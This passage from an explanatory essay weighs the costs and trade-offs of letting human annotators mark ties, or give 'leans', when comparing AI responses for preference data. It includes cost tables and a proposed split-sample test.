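Fixed payments penalize careful people most, because their hourly wage falls as they take longer. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) expected 20 two-way choices to take 10 minutes, but people took 26.1 minutes on average, or 78 seconds per choice. The payment was fixed at $1.45, so the hourly wage fell from the planned $8.70 to $3.33. Someone who took 40 minutes would have earned about $2.18 an hour.

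For pay, Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends at least $12 an hour on its recruitment platform and adds a fee of about 43% for companies, which makes $17.14. At 78 seconds each, a comparison costs about 37 cents. This falls within the range of $0.10 to $0.70 that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports for its trained annotators. If a follow-up question takes 10 seconds, because the annotator has already read both responses, the costs before tax are:

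| Design | Hours of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice on 1,000 comparisons | 22 | $373 |
| Tie button on 1,429 comparisons | 31 | $533 |
| The same, with a lean question after each tie | 32 | $553 |
| The same, with a 10-second question after every answer | 35 | $601 |
| Tie button and five annotators on each of 1,429 comparisons | 155 | $2,664 |

Asking for leans adds $20 to the cost, or about 4%, and yields up to 429 more answers at roughly 5 cents each. Even if the question took 30 seconds, it would add only $61. Specialists cost far more per hour, but the percentage increase would be similar.

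Having five annotators judge each comparison costs five times as much, but it yields about 5,000 clear choices. A developer who needs only 1,000 could have five people judge each of 286 pairs for about $533. The data would then cover a narrower range of requests, but would show where people disagree or hesitate.

Keeping ties that annotators have already recorded costs almost nothing. In the $533 project, dropping them throws away about $160 of paid work. Old ties can't show why annotators hesitated or which response they leaned toward, but they can show who hesitates and on which pairs. They won't make small differences between AI models easier to detect. Lee recalculated the margins between models with ties as half-votes, and again with every tie counted against one of the models, and neither method helped.

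### Choosing a design and testing it

The best design depends on why annotators hesitate:

| Reason for hesitating | What to ask | What to do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sees no real difference | A plain tie | Count half a vote for each response |
| Dislikes both responses | "Both bad" | Have someone write a better response |
| Is torn between different merits | "Each is better in a different way", then a lean | Train on the lean, and use the tie to limit the model's confidence |
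| Knows too little | "I'm not the right person to judge this" | Send the pair to a specialist |
| Has a view but would rather not record it | A private forced choice | Compare the result with a version that allows ties |
| Wants to save effort | Equally long questions after ties and choices, with hourly pay | Watch for ties that increase during a session |

Before paying for a new design, a data team can run a small split-sample test, which gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups:

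1. The team picks 40 pairs that contrast the same two qualities, such as bluntness and gentleness.
2. It randomly assigns 200 annotators to two equal groups, pays everyone by the hour, and has each person judge all 40 pairs in random order.
3. One group must choose a side. The other can mark a tie, but then has to give a reason and a lean.
4. The team compares the share of votes for the blunter responses in the forced-choice group, among the other group's clear choices, and among that group's choices and leans combined.

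With a 30% tie rate and 10 seconds for each follow-up question, this would cost about $3,100. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.4-point difference between the groups. It would probably miss a 1-point shift like the average one in the policy survey. The effect of dropping ties is easier to measure because the comparison is within one group.

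If the leans split like the clear choices, dropping ties only makes the dataset smaller, and the team doesn't need to pay for the lean question. If they split evenly, half-votes are enough. If they favor the other side, the lean question is worth the extra 4% in every later round. If the two groups still differ after the team adds the leans, the tie button or the follow-up question has probably changed how people answer, and the team should find out which before collecting more data.
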